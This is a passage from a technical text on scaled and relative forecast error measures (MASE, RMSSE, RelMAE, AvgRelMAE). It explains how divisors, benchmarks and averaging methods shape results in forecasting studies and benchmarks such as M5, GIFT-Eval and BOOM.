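Real data rarely show how much of a score comes from a lucky or unlucky divisor, because each series has only one history. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) simulated series to compare classical forecasting methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network with 330 million parameters that Google had trained on a large collection of series and released in August 2026. Using simulated series also meant that the network could not have seen them in training.

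They used nine processes, including seasonal series, a series with a sudden jump and intermittent demand. For each process they drew 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 7,200. Every method forecast the next 12 steps of each series. They fixed the processes, methods and main measures before producing any forecasts.

On a seasonal process with $m = 12$, a history of 24 observations leaves 12 seasonal changes to average. The divisor of MASE had a coefficient of variation $c$ of 0.33 across the 200 series. Twelve independent changes would have given about 0.22, but neighbouring changes in this process are correlated and so carry less information. With 200 observations, $c$ fell to 0.09. If the errors are unrelated to the divisor, its variation multiplies the average MASE by approximately $1 + c^2$, an increase of about 11% for the short histories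 and less than 1% for the long ones.

On another seasonal process, however, the coefficient of variation stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length. The slope of that process wanders over time, which probably gives each series its own typical yearly change however long the record is. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore call the absolute MASE values on these processes imprecise and rely on comparing methods on the same series, where the divisor is the same.

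They avoided a related problem when they used 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition to test how much history the methods need. They gave each method only the last 24, 48 or 96 observations, but always calculated the divisor from the full history. The seasonal naive forecast uses only the last 12 months, so its MASE was 1.306 every time. A divisor from the shortened history would have changed its score even though its forecasts were the same.

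The choice of measure mattered most on the intermittent process, where a sale occurred in 30% of periods. MAPE was undefined for all of these series because each contained a zero. The next table gives the other results for histories of 200 observations. AutoARIMA is a classical method that automatically selects a model of how each value depends on earlier values and errors.

| Measure | Naive | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
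|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 1.005 | 0.939 | 0.694 |
| RMSSE | 0.923 | 0.706 | 0.797 |
| sMAPE | 86% | 169% | 199% |

A different method does best on each measure. TimesFM-3 forecasts the median, which was close to zero here, so it does well on absolute errors. A forecast of exactly zero had an even lower MASE at every length. AutoARIMA does well on squared errors because its forecasts are close to the mean. The naive forecast does best on sMAPE because it is often exactly zero, and the study counted a zero forecast of a zero outcome as perfect.

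TimesFM-3 also supplies nine quantiles of its forecast distribution. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the average of these quantiles as the forecast, the RMSSE fell to between 0.69 and 0.76, depending on the length of the history, but the MASE rose to about 1. On this process, the model did not improve on forecasting the mean of the history, which gave an RMSSE between 0.69 and 0.74, close to the theoretical 0.71 for independent observations.

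Another change of ranking in the study can be explained by how the results were averaged. On the first seasonal process, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE, while AutoARIMA had the lowest MASE for every history of 48 observations or more. Ebrahim and colleagues attribute this to MAPE's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts. But their single MAPE for each process combines all four history lengths, including the shortest, where AutoARIMA failed badly. Averaging their MASE results over the same four lengths puts all six methods in the same order as MAPE does. The series had a level of about 100, far from zero, so there was little reason to expect the two measures to rank the methods differently.

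### Why the M5 competition squared the errors

The M4 competition scored point forecasts by a combination of sMAPE and MASE. In its successor, M5, entrants forecast daily unit sales at Walmart 28 days ahead. The 42,840 series covered 3,049 products in 10 stores, as well as totals for groups of them. According to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page, most of the series were intermittent. No earlier M competition had included such series.

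*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) lists among the competition's new features a measure that approximates the mean of the series being forecast. MASE would have rewarded a forecast of zero for any product that sells on fewer than half of all days. Means also add up across products and days, whereas medians that are mostly zero would add up to far less than the store sells.

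RMSSE was a natural choice because it keeps the advantages of MASE's divisor and uses squared errors. But it favors forecasts of the mean only approximately, because it takes the root for each series before the evaluator averages the scores. As with sRMSE, a forecast below the mean can score best when the whole test window could turn out high or low. For a product whose daily sales vary independently around a stable mean, 28 days are enough to make this effect small.

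Squaring also makes the divisor more sensitive to single events. The lubricant's sales rose to 11 units in one month and fell the next, and these two changes account for 38% of the divisor of MASE and 59% of the mean squared change in RMSSE. A supermarket product with one large past promotion can therefore have a low RMSSE for years.

### The seasonal lag

The same forecasts can have a different MASE depending on the choice of $m$. Suppose an ice-cream maker sold 50, 200, 120 and 30 crates in the four quarters of one year and 56, 212, 114 and 34 in the next. The average change from one quarter to the next is 97 crates, but the average change from the same quarter a year earlier is 7. If the forecasts miss by 7 crates, the MASE is 0.07 with $m = 1$ and 1.0 with $m = 4$. The second figure is more informative because the ice-cream maker already knows that sales rise and fall with the seasons.

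In *The Complexity Router*, Soni, Guduguntla and Das (2026) compared large pretrained networks with small models on the 4,227 daily series of the M4 competition. They assumed a weekly pattern, so they divided the errors by the average change over seven days. The three best models had MASEs between 1.21 and 1.25. The competition had used the change from one day to the next, so the paper warns that its MASEs are not comparable with the competition's results.

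On a random walk, changes over seven days are on average $\sqrt{7} = 2.65$ times as large as changes over one day, so a naive forecast for the next 14 days would have an expected MASE of 2.61 with the daily divisor and 0.99 with the weekly one. Someone who compared the 0.99 with a table of scores that used the daily divisor could wrongly conclude that the naive forecast had beaten every method in the table.

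A difference in $m$ can arise by accident. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), who describe a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks in *fev-bench*, point out that an update to pandas, a widely used Python library for data tables, may change the inferred frequency of a series. This can change the seasonal period $m$, and therefore the MASE, even when the data and forecasts stay the same. Publishing $m$ next to every MASE makes such differences visible.

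Shchur and colleagues also acknowledge that MASE can have numerical problems when the seasonal changes of an intermittent series are close to zero. They checked their own tasks and report no such problems, but anyone who uses the software on new data has to repeat the check. They also publish WAPE, which doesn't depend on past changes.

Their tasks must have at least $2H + 1$ past observations before the first forecast, which rules out the shortest histories but doesn't guarantee a steady divisor. With monthly data and a six-month horizon, the minimum is 13 observations, which contain exactly one 12-month change. Requiring a minimum number of seasonal changes would be a more direct safeguard. Publishing the smallest divisors in the dataset, relative to each series' own errors, would be too, since the series with those divisors are the most likely to dominate an average.

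### Testing whether two methods are equally accurate

Franses supports MASE because its fixed divisor leaves the Diebold–Mariano test valid. His simulations included two versions of a series centred on zero. In the first, both components varied around zero. In the second, one component varied around 10 and the other around −10, so they cancelled. With percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the latest change, the distribution of the test statistic was far from normal. It also differed between the two versions, so one new set of critical values could not correct the test.

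For a single series, this argument favours MASE over measures with a changing divisor, but not over the MAE in original units. Across many series the divisors differ, and small ones can again make MASE very large. If the changes are independent and normal, then by the same reasoning as for WAPE, MASE has an infinite expected value when the divisor is based on one change and an infinite variance when it is based on two. The usual test on the average needs at least three changes to be valid, and many more to be reliable.

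Ebrahim and colleagues instead used a test based on ranks, which a few enormous scores cannot dominate. It agreed with a standard t-test in 163 of 180 comparisons. Many of the disagreements came from intermittent demand, where TimesFM-3 was better than the naive forecast at every length under the t-test but no different under the rank test. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value. For about 70% of these series that value was zero, and the naive forecast was slightly better than TimesFM-3. For the others it repeated a sale of several units for 12 periods and did very badly. The t-test compares average errors, while the rank test reflects performance on the typical series.

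### What a MASE of 1.3 means

People who use forecasts often complain that MASE is hard to interpret. A shop manager can picture an error of 25 units or 12.5% of sales, but "1.5 times the average past change" needs explaining, especially in its seasonal form, "1.5 times the average change from the same month a year earlier". Publishing the divisor helps, because readers can multiply it by the MASE to get the MAE, which for product A is 1.5 × 16.7 ≈ 25 units.

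A MASE of 1 causes the most confusion. The seasonal naive baseline's own score in the test window can be quite different from 1, although Soni and colleagues write that a MASE of 1.0 equals that baseline. Errors grow with the horizon, and the test window may also be more volatile than the past. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, the naive or seasonal naive forecast had an average MASE from 0.80 to 5.42, depending on the process and the length of the history. The highest value came from a growing series, on which the naive forecast fell further behind at every step.

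The seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 1.306 on the 1,000 M4 series, so a method with a MASE of 1.2 would have been better, although a reader who took 1 as the dividing line would have rejected it. The only way to tell whether a method beats the naive forecast is to score the naive forecast in the same test window.

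## Comparing with a benchmark on the same test window

An evaluator who has scored the naive forecast on the test window can divide the method's error by the naive forecast's error. A result below 1 means that the method was more accurate than the naive forecast over that window. The ratio does not depend on the level of the series, so a series at or below zero causes no trouble. The ratio fails when the naive forecast's error is zero or close to zero.

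### One ratio per month, or one per window

The relative error at a single time step is $e_t/e^b_t$, where $e_t$ is the method's error and $e^b_t$ is the benchmark's. The shop from the earlier examples sold 16 units of product B in the last month of its history, so the naive forecast for each of the next four months is 16.

| Product B | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
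| Observed | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 | |
| Absolute error, shop | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Absolute error, naive | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ratio | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | infinite | 0.50 |

Sales returned to 16 in month 4, so the naive forecast had zero error that month and the average of the four ratios is infinite. Leaving out month 4 gives an average of 0.33, but this makes the shop's forecasts look better than they were because it removes the naive forecast's best month.

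Dividing the whole-window errors avoids this:

$$\text{RelMAE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_b}, \qquad \text{RelRMSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{RMSE}_b}.$$

For product B, the RelMAE is 0.50 and the RelRMSE is 0.43. Both are finite unless the benchmark forecast is exactly right in every month of the window.

RelMAE and MASE can differ widely, as they do for product A. The shop's MASE was 1.5, which looks worse than naive, but its RelMAE was 0.33. Sales rose from 150 to 250 during the test window, so the naive forecast missed by 75 units on average. The shop's forecast missed by 25, a third as much.

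Sales are whole numbers, so a benchmark forecast is sometimes exactly right. In the consumer-goods data that Davydenko and Fildes studied, where few months had zero demand, the company's statistical forecast was exactly right 47 times in 6,882. A single benchmark error of zero makes the mean relative error infinite or undefined. On intermittent series, a naive forecast of zero is right most of the time.

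With continuous data, the benchmark's error has zero probability of being exactly zero, but it is close to zero often enough to make the expected ratio infinite, just as observed values near zero do for percentage errors. Some evaluators therefore use the geometric mean of the absolute relative errors (GMRAE), which is much more stable but can still favour the wrong method. Davydenko and Fildes compare method A, whose errors are mostly small but occasionally very large (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), with method B, whose errors are normal with the same variance. The RelRMSE of A against B is 1 and the ratio of their expected absolute errors is 0.80, but the GMRAE is 0.69. If B's variance falls from 3 to 2.5, the RelRMSE rises to 1.10, which favours B, but the GMRAE is 0.76, which still favours A. This happens because the geometric mean averages errors on a logarithmic scale,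 where errors very close to zero greatly improve a method's score, even though that extra accuracy may not matter to the user.

### Averaging ratios over series

Suppose a method halves the benchmark's MAE on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 1/2 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the benchmark. If the evaluator instead treats the method as the benchmark, the ratios are 2 and 1/2 and the mean is still 1.25, so the original benchmark looks 25% worse than the method.

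Davydenko and Fildes explain this as an imbalance between gains and losses. Relative to the benchmark, cutting the MAE from 20 to 10 lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.5, while raising it from 10 to 20 increases the ratio from 1 to 2. A better forecast can't lower the ratio below 0, but a worse one can raise it without limit. They apply the same criticism to MASE, which for forecasts at a fixed horizon is an arithmetic mean of such ratios.

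The geometric mean of 1/2 and 2 is 1. Davydenko and Fildes therefore define the average relative MAE as

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the RelMAE on series $i$ and $n_i$ the number of forecasts there. A value of 0.90 means that the method's MAE was 10% lower than the benchmark's on average, in this proportional sense.

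Rankings by geometric mean do not depend on the benchmark. If two methods have MAEs of $a_i$ and $c_i$ on series $i$ and the benchmark has $b_i$, then

$$\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i} - \ln\frac{c_i}{b_i} = \ln\frac{a_i}{c_i},$$

and $b_i$ has disappeared before any averaging takes place. An arithmetic mean has no such protection, as two invented series show:

| | MAE, series 1 | MAE, series 2 | Arithmetic, against naive | Arithmetic, against seasonal naive | Geometric, against naive | Geometric, against seasonal naive |
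|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | 20 | 1 | | 1 | |
| Seasonal naive | 20 | 8 | | 1 | | 1 |
| Method X | 10 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Method Y | 6 | 14 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Y has the better arithmetic mean when the benchmark is the naive forecast, but X does when the benchmark is the seasonal one. Y's geometric mean is 8% better than X's with either benchmark.

This also lets a reader change the benchmark afterwards. Modern Forecasting scored three automatic methods on 111 monthly demographic series from the M3 competition. Against the naive forecast, complex exponential smoothing had an average relative MAE of 0.634, and ordinary exponential smoothing had 0.880. Dividing 0.634 by 0.880 gives 0.72, the same result as recomputing every ratio with ordinary exponential smoothing as the benchmark.

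Davydenko and Fildes call the geometric mean "the correct average" for such ratios, which is true if halving the error on one series should make up for doubling it on another. A user who pays for every unit missed may disagree. If the benchmark misses by 10 units on each of two series and the method misses by 5 and 20, the method's total error is 25% higher, but the geometric mean of the ratios is 1. The arithmetic mean, 1.25, matches the change in total error here only because the benchmark's errors are the same size on both series, so it isn't a dependable guide to the total either. Someone who cares about the total should add up the errors.

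### Did managers improve the forecasts?

Davydenko and Fildes developed AvgRelMAE to find out whether the managers in their consumer-goods study had improved the company's statistical forecasts. The data covered one-month-ahead forecasts for 412 products from March 2004 to July 2007. Managers changed 4,779 of the 6,882 forecasts, raising 3,394 and lowering 1,385. A typical increase was about 51% and a typical reduction about 25%.

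The benchmark was the unadjusted statistical forecast. It suits the question better than a naive forecast because the company would have used the statistical forecast if the managers had not adjusted it.

| Measure | Upward, before | Upward, after | All, before | All, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% | 61.5% | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median percentage error | 25.5% | 20.7% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
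| Mean MAD/Mean | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Mean MAD/Mean, 5% trimmed | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| MASE | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| GMRAE | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE, 5% trimmed | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The upward adjustments made the forecasts much less accurate according to MAPE, made no difference according to MASE, and improved accuracy according to the median percentage error and AvgRelMAE. Across all adjustments, the mean MAD/Mean ratio (each product's MAE divided by its mean demand) rose slightly, but it fell when 5% of the values were trimmed. The same trimming changed AvgRelMAE only from 0.90 to 0.89.

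MAPE's bias against upward adjustments explains part of the conflict. It can't explain the MAD/Mean result, because dividing by a single product's mean demand does not change which forecast has the lower error. The disagreement with AvgRelMAE must come from how the two measures combine products. Suppose adjustments improve MAD/Mean from 0.30 to 0.25 on nine products and worsen it from 1.0 to 2.0 on a tenth. The mean rises from 0.37 to 0.425, which indicates worse forecasts, while AvgRelMAE is 0.91, which indicates better ones. Both are accurate, and a manager would want to know about the tenth product as well as the other nine.

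A simple count supports the more favourable reading, as the managers' changes brought the forecast closer to actual demand in 57% of cases (53% of increases and 66% of reductions). In a later book chapter, *Forecast Error Measures*, Davydenko and Fildes (2016) tested the logarithms of the relative MAEs with a rank-based test and found a significant improvement for both increases and reductions, though the evidence was much weaker for increases ($p<0.05$).

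The study covers one company and one horizon. The 10% is also an average over products, weighted by the number of adjustments, so the company's total error in units may have changed by a different amount.

### Perfect forecasts and short windows

If a method makes no error on one series, its RelMAE for that series is 0, which makes the geometric mean over all series 0 too. If the benchmark makes no error on a series, the mean is infinite. Davydenko and Fildes consider AvgRelMAE suitable for intermittent demand, with the sole limitation that every MAE must be above zero, but this limitation is serious when test windows are short.

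Suppose 1,000 products each have no sales in 70% of months, and the months are independent. The naive forecast makes no error over a four-month test window if the last historical month and all four test months have no sales, which happens for about 168 products ($0.7^5 \approx 16.8\%$). Modern Forecasting recommends replacing the naive benchmark with the historical mean for such data. This keeps the denominator from being zero, but the numerator can still be zero. A method that always forecasts zero has no error on the roughly 240 products that sell nothing in the test window, so its AvgRelMAE over all 1,000 products is 0, the best possible score, however badly it does on the other 760.

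Near-perfect forecasts cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a method's RelMAE is 1.10 on 99 series and 0.000001 on one series that hardly moves. The geometric mean is 0.96, so the method seems better than the benchmark although it was worse on 99 of the 100 series. In their benchmark suite, Shchur and colleagues limit this effect by replacing any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100. In this example, that raises the mean to 1.05. They point out that once a ratio passes one of these limits, rankings can depend on the choice of benchmark method.

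Modern Forecasting suggests investigating series with a ratio of zero or infinity and probably removing them. It argues that a perfect forecast over a whole window usually means there was nothing to forecast, such as when a customer has already ordered 500 bottles of beer a day for the coming week. Removing a few such series is reasonable, but removing a quarter of them, as might happen with a spare-parts warehouse, is not.

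A short window also brings back the problems of relative errors. With one forecast per series, RelMAE is the absolute relative error, and AvgRelMAE is the GMRAE. In the earlier comparison of methods A and B, AvgRelMAE would then be about 0.69. As the windows grew longer, it would approach the true ratio of expected absolute errors, 0.80. Davydenko and Fildes found in experiments that this bias becomes negligible with more than four forecasts per series, or more than five according to the later chapter.

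Their own data came close to that limit, with only about 3.4 reductions per product, so the 29% improvement they report for reductions could contain some bias. The bias is probably small, because the GMRAE, where it should be largest, was 0.70, almost the same as the AvgRelMAE of 0.71. A multi-step evaluation may need more than five forecasts, since all the errors from one origin tend to be too high or too low together.

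### Electricity prices

RelMAE suits electricity prices because they can be zero or negative but almost never repeat exactly from one day to the next. Suppose the prices in four hours of a sunny Sunday are 30, 5, −10 and −25 euros per megawatt-hour. Their mean is zero, so the MAE can't be divided by it. A model that forecast 26, 8, −4 and −22 has an MAE of 4 euros. The naive forecast repeats the previous day's prices, which were 42, 13, 2 and −17, and has an MAE of 10 euros. The RelMAE is 0.40, and it would still be 0.40 if all the prices and forecasts were 50 euros higher.

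epftoolbox, a Python library for forecasting electricity prices, prefers RelMAE to MASE. The documentation page epftoolbox's *rMAE* gives several reasons. Models often learn from histories of different lengths, and then each model's MASE has its own divisor. An average of such models has no single history at all. These two objections disappear if the evaluator computes every divisor from one common history. The remaining argument is harder to answer. If the history contains price spikes and the test period is calm, MASE is low, and if the two periods are the other way round, it is high. RelMAE takes both errors from the same period, so a spike raises the numerator and the denominator together.

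The size of the improvement still depends on the benchmark. The same page lists results for an average of several neural networks on Nordic prices from late 2016 to late 2018. The RelMAE is 0.403 against the price one week earlier and 0.527 against the standard benchmark in this field, which uses the previous day's price from Tuesday to Friday and the previous week's price from Saturday to Monday. The MAE of the same forecasts is therefore 60% or 47% lower than that of a "naive" forecast, depending on which one is used. The choice can't change the ranking of models within one market, but a 0.40 in one study and a 0.50 in another may differ only because the studies used different benchmarks.

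The evaluator should also score the benchmark on the same hours as the model. The formula on the page builds the naive forecast from the test data alone, so a weekly benchmark has no forecast for the first week. This hardly matters in a two-year test, but in a two-week test the model's average error would cover both weeks and the benchmark's only the second. If both missed a spike in the second week by the same amount, the spike would raise the benchmark's average twice as much as the model's. The evaluator can fix this by using the last week of data before the test as the forecast for the first week.

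*Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market* (2024) applies RelMAE to the Irish market, where prices had risen enormously, to see whether the models had become less accurate or their MAE had risen only because prices had. RelMAE doesn't quite test this, because it compares the models' errors with those of a simple forecast, the previous day's price, rather than with the price level. If the MAE doubles while RelMAE stays the same, the simple forecast's error has also doubled, so the market has become harder to forecast by that rule. A trader's losses from forecast errors may still have doubled.

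*Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* reports both RelMAE and the symmetric percentage error for prices that include zeros. When the price is zero, the symmetric error is 200% for any non-zero forecast, so only RelMAE is helpful in those hours.

### Large collections of datasets

Benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models now use a similar calculation. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) uses 144,000 series and has 97 configurations, each a combination of a dataset, a sampling frequency and a forecast length. It originally scored point forecasts by MAPE and divided each result by the MAPE of the seasonal naive forecast.

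Dividing one MAPE by another does not fix the problem with observed values near zero, because each error has already been divided by its own observed value. On the nature datasets, an automatic version of Theta, a classical forecasting method, had a MAPE 5.15 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, but its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates the whole forecast distribution, was only 3% worse. Values close to zero may well explain the gap, although the two scores also measure different things.

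*t0* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model, describes the current procedure for GIFT-Eval, which it calls the standard benchmark for such models. The evaluator divides the model's MASE in each of the 97 configurations by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE in the same configuration, then takes the geometric mean of the ratios. The *t0* model scores 0.724.

For a configuration with one series, this is simply RelMAE, because MASE's in-sample divisor $D$ cancels:

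$$\frac{\text{MAE}/D}{\text{MAE}_b/D} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_b}.$$

With many series, the evaluator averages the MASEs before dividing, so the divisors no longer cancel. Suppose a model has a MASE of 0.9 on 99 series where the benchmark has 1.0. The hundredth series is the regulated price from the previous section, which changed once in three years. The model misses it by 5 and the benchmark by 2, which gives MASEs of 87.5 and 35. The ratio of the averages is then 1.32, so the model appears 32% worse than the benchmark. The geometric mean of the 100 separate RelMAEs is 0.91. GIFT-Eval takes its geometric mean across configurations, so it limits the influence of one strange configuration, but not of one strange series within a configuration.

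*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate ratio for each of 190 variables, such as commodity prices and search trends, then takes the geometric mean to make the results depend less on the choice of benchmark. By contrast, *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides 10,000 forecasting tasks into 78 groups and first averages the MASEs within each group, as GIFT-Eval does.

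Outliers affect the geometric mean used in the 190-variable benchmark, but less than they would an arithmetic mean. If a model's ratio on one variable rises from 1 to 10, the geometric mean rises by 1.2%. An arithmetic mean would rise by 4.7% if the other ratios were all 1. One method in the benchmark used a language model to write code that revised another model's forecasts. It scored 0.713, compared with 0.650 and 0.645 for the two models on their own. Its geometric mean was worse, according to the study, because its errors had a wider spread and more severe outliers.

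GIFT-Eval-CTX tests whether models can use information about the future, and it also publishes results by horizon. Given only the history, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.851 at short horizons, 1.071 at medium and 1.049 at long. These scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast, whose errors also change with the horizon, so the slight improvement from medium to long does not mean that the model's long-horizon forecasts were more accurate. GIFT-Eval-CTX includes only stretches of data that leading forecasting models had found difficult, so its scores are not comparable with GIFT-Eval's.

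*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) divides the model's error by that of the naive forecast and subtracts the geometric mean of these ratios from 1, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. One of its error measures is WAPE. When two WAPEs have the same total in the denominator, the total cancels and their ratio is a RelMAE, so a low level causes no problem unless the total is exactly zero. However, the naive forecast repeats the last observed value, which is easy to beat on strongly seasonal series, so a large improvement there may only show that the model captures the seasonal pattern.

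Benchmark designers must also decide how to score a model that crashes or runs out of time. Shchur and colleagues substitute the seasonal naive forecast's error, which makes the ratio 1. This penalizes a good model mildly, but it gives a model that would have scored 1.5 on that task a better score than if it had finished.

### Series that hardly move

In *This Time is Different*, Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) had to deal with many series in the BOOM benchmark that stay flat except for rare spikes. BOOM contains 2,807 sets of series from the monitoring data of Datadog, a software company, such as the number of failed requests to a service. On a flat stretch, the seasonal naive forecast and a good model can both have zero error.

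The evaluation follows GIFT-Eval's procedure with two changes, one of which is to use a shifted geometric mean. This adds a constant $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so a perfect forecast no longer makes the whole average zero.

The constant determines how much a perfect forecast lowers the shifted mean. If a model equals the benchmark on 99 series and is perfect on one, the shifted mean is 0.89 with BOOM's constant and would be 0.93 with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The difference is unimportant in BOOM as long as few forecasts are perfect, because BOOM contains about 7,400 evaluations and a single zero lowers the average by less than 0.2%. Copying the constant is riskier in an evaluation with only 100 series.

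The other change deals with zero denominators. If the seasonal naive forecast has no error in the history or in a test window, Cohen and colleagues move the series to a separate group and score it by plain MAE. One such window in one series moves the whole set, which can contain up to 100 series. They had already standardised every series using the first 90% of its data, so the MAEs in this group share a scale and an ordinary average makes sense.

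The separate group omits some difficult cases. Before scoring any model, Cohen and colleagues removed series that were constant throughout the history and then changed scale abnormally in the test period, because nobody could have forecast the change. The results therefore provide little evidence of how models perform when a flat series suddenly starts to vary.

In the separate group, all ten pretrained models had an MAE of 0.014 or less, so their point forecasts were nearly perfect. Dividing these tiny errors by the benchmark's errors would have produced huge or infinite scores. Toto, the company's own model, had the best overall scores on the rest of BOOM, but its CRPS on the flat series was 0.025, the second-worst of the ten, apparently because it predicted unnecessarily wide ranges of values for some of these series.

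## Original units, fixed divisors, logarithms and ranks

The BOOM benchmark scores its flattest series by unscaled MAE because dividing by a very small number can inflate the error. An evaluator can also divide by a number fixed in advance, compare logarithms, or count how often one method beats another. Each option weights the series differently.

### Leaving errors in original units

If the forecasts and observations are non-negative, no absolute error can exceed the larger of the two values, so the MAE and RMSE approach zero when both values do. In a window with no sales, the MAE also distinguishes a forecast of 0.2 units a month from one of 50, which the WAPE can't do. If the errors don't shrink as the level of the series falls, the MAE stays the same.

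Original units are the natural choice for a single series, because there are no errors to combine across series. They also work for many series that share a unit. Hewamalage and colleagues write that scaling is perhaps unnecessary when the series have meaningful scales, as retail sales usually do. Unscaled errors also avoid the problems that trends and level shifts cause in a divisor.

Original units are most useful when cost is proportional to the number of units in error. Suppose each litre of milk ordered in error costs a supermarket chain 0.60 euros. A large store sells 2,000 litres a day with an MAE of 100 litres, and a small one sells 20 litres a day with an MAE of 10. The small store has the worse WAPE (50% against 5%), but halving its error saves 3 euros a day, while cutting the large store's error by a tenth saves 6.

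The usual objection is that high-volume series determine the result, as Chatfield found in the M-competition. The large store accounts for 91% of the total error, so a method could forecast the small store badly and still have the lowest total error. Hewamalage and colleagues reply that accuracy on the largest series can be a valid objective. A chain that wants to waste less milk overall has that objective, but the manager of the small store doesn't. Reporting the MAE separately for large and small stores gives both the figure they need.

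*Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) shows how completely the choice of weights can reverse a comparison. It sets MAPE against a loss function that gives large areas more weight:

| Scenario | MAPE | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every area has an error of 2% | 2.00% | 11.08 |
| Smaller errors, except in the smallest area | 2.50% | 2.90 |
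| Generally smaller errors, but a much larger one in the largest area | 1.97% | 18.19 |

The two measures rank the three scenarios in exactly opposite orders.

Cost can also depend on when an error occurs. Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020), in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts*, describe a customer who orders 8 units in period 9. Two models both forecast the order one period early, but model A forecasts all 8 units and model B only 4. Both are right in the other 12 periods.

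| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| RMSE | 3.02 | 2.39 |
| Stock cost | 0.14 | 2.00 |

The MAE counts model A's early delivery twice, as 8 units too many and then 8 too few. In a warehouse, the only consequence is storing 8 units for one period. Model B leaves the customer 4 units short, and the stock cost rises for as long as the shortage lasts. Martin and colleagues weight shortages three times as heavily as storage and assume that unfilled orders stay open. That assumption suits the car parts they studied better than it suits milk, because a customer who finds an empty shelf buys milk elsewhere.

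### Divisors fixed in advance

Operators of wind farms often divide the MAE by installed capacity, the most that the turbines can produce. Suppose a farm has a capacity of 100 megawatts:

| | Mean output | MAE | MAE / capacity | MAE / mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy week | 60 MW | 9 MW | 9% | 15% |
| Calm week | 2 MW | 1.5 MW | 1.5% | 75% |

Capacity stays at 100 megawatts when the wind drops, so an hour with no output doesn't make the divisor zero. For a single farm, methods rank in the same order as they do by unscaled MAE. Dividing by capacity makes large and small farms comparable, but it favours sheltered sites, where output and errors are both usually low. Errors also look smaller as a percentage of capacity than as a percentage of average output. If the farm averages 30 megawatts, an error of 6% of capacity is 20% of average output.

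Population plays the same role in epidemic forecasting, where errors are often given per 100,000 people. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, explain that an evaluator may rescale forecasts and outcomes by population, past case counts or anything else that depends neither on the forecast nor on information unknown when the forecaster made it. Dividing by the case count that later occurs breaks this rule and can reward dishonest forecasts, as MAPE does.

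### The training standard deviation

Machine-learning benchmarks for long horizons usually divide errors by the standard deviation of the training data. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) trace the standard protocol to the forecasting model Informer in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*. Under this protocol, researchers forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead on a few public datasets, such as measurements from electricity transformers and a German weather station, and report the average MSE and MAE.

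They first standardise each series by subtracting its training mean $\mu$ and dividing by its training standard deviation $\sigma$. Recent papers that compute their scores on the standardised data include *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) and *FreqLite* (2026), which gives comparability across papers as a reason. The mean cancels from the error:

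$$\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}-\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{y-f}{\sigma}.$$

The published MAE is therefore the ordinary MAE divided by $\sigma$, and the published MSE is the ordinary MSE divided by $\sigma^2$. Neither depends on how far the series is from zero. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) leaves out MAPE because standardised values can be close to zero.

The divisor can still be far too small or far too large. The next table shows the score for a forecast error of 5 after three invented 36-month histories.

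| Training history | Standard deviation | Scaled error | Scaled squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 90 and 110 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 every month, except one at 101 | 0.16 | 30 | 926 |
| Alternates between 90 and 110, with one value recorded as −9,999 | 1,660 | 0.003 | 0.000009 |

The nearly constant series would dominate any average that includes it. If nine other series each had a scaled MSE of 0.4, the average across all ten would be 93. A history that never changes has a standard deviation of zero, so the score is undefined.

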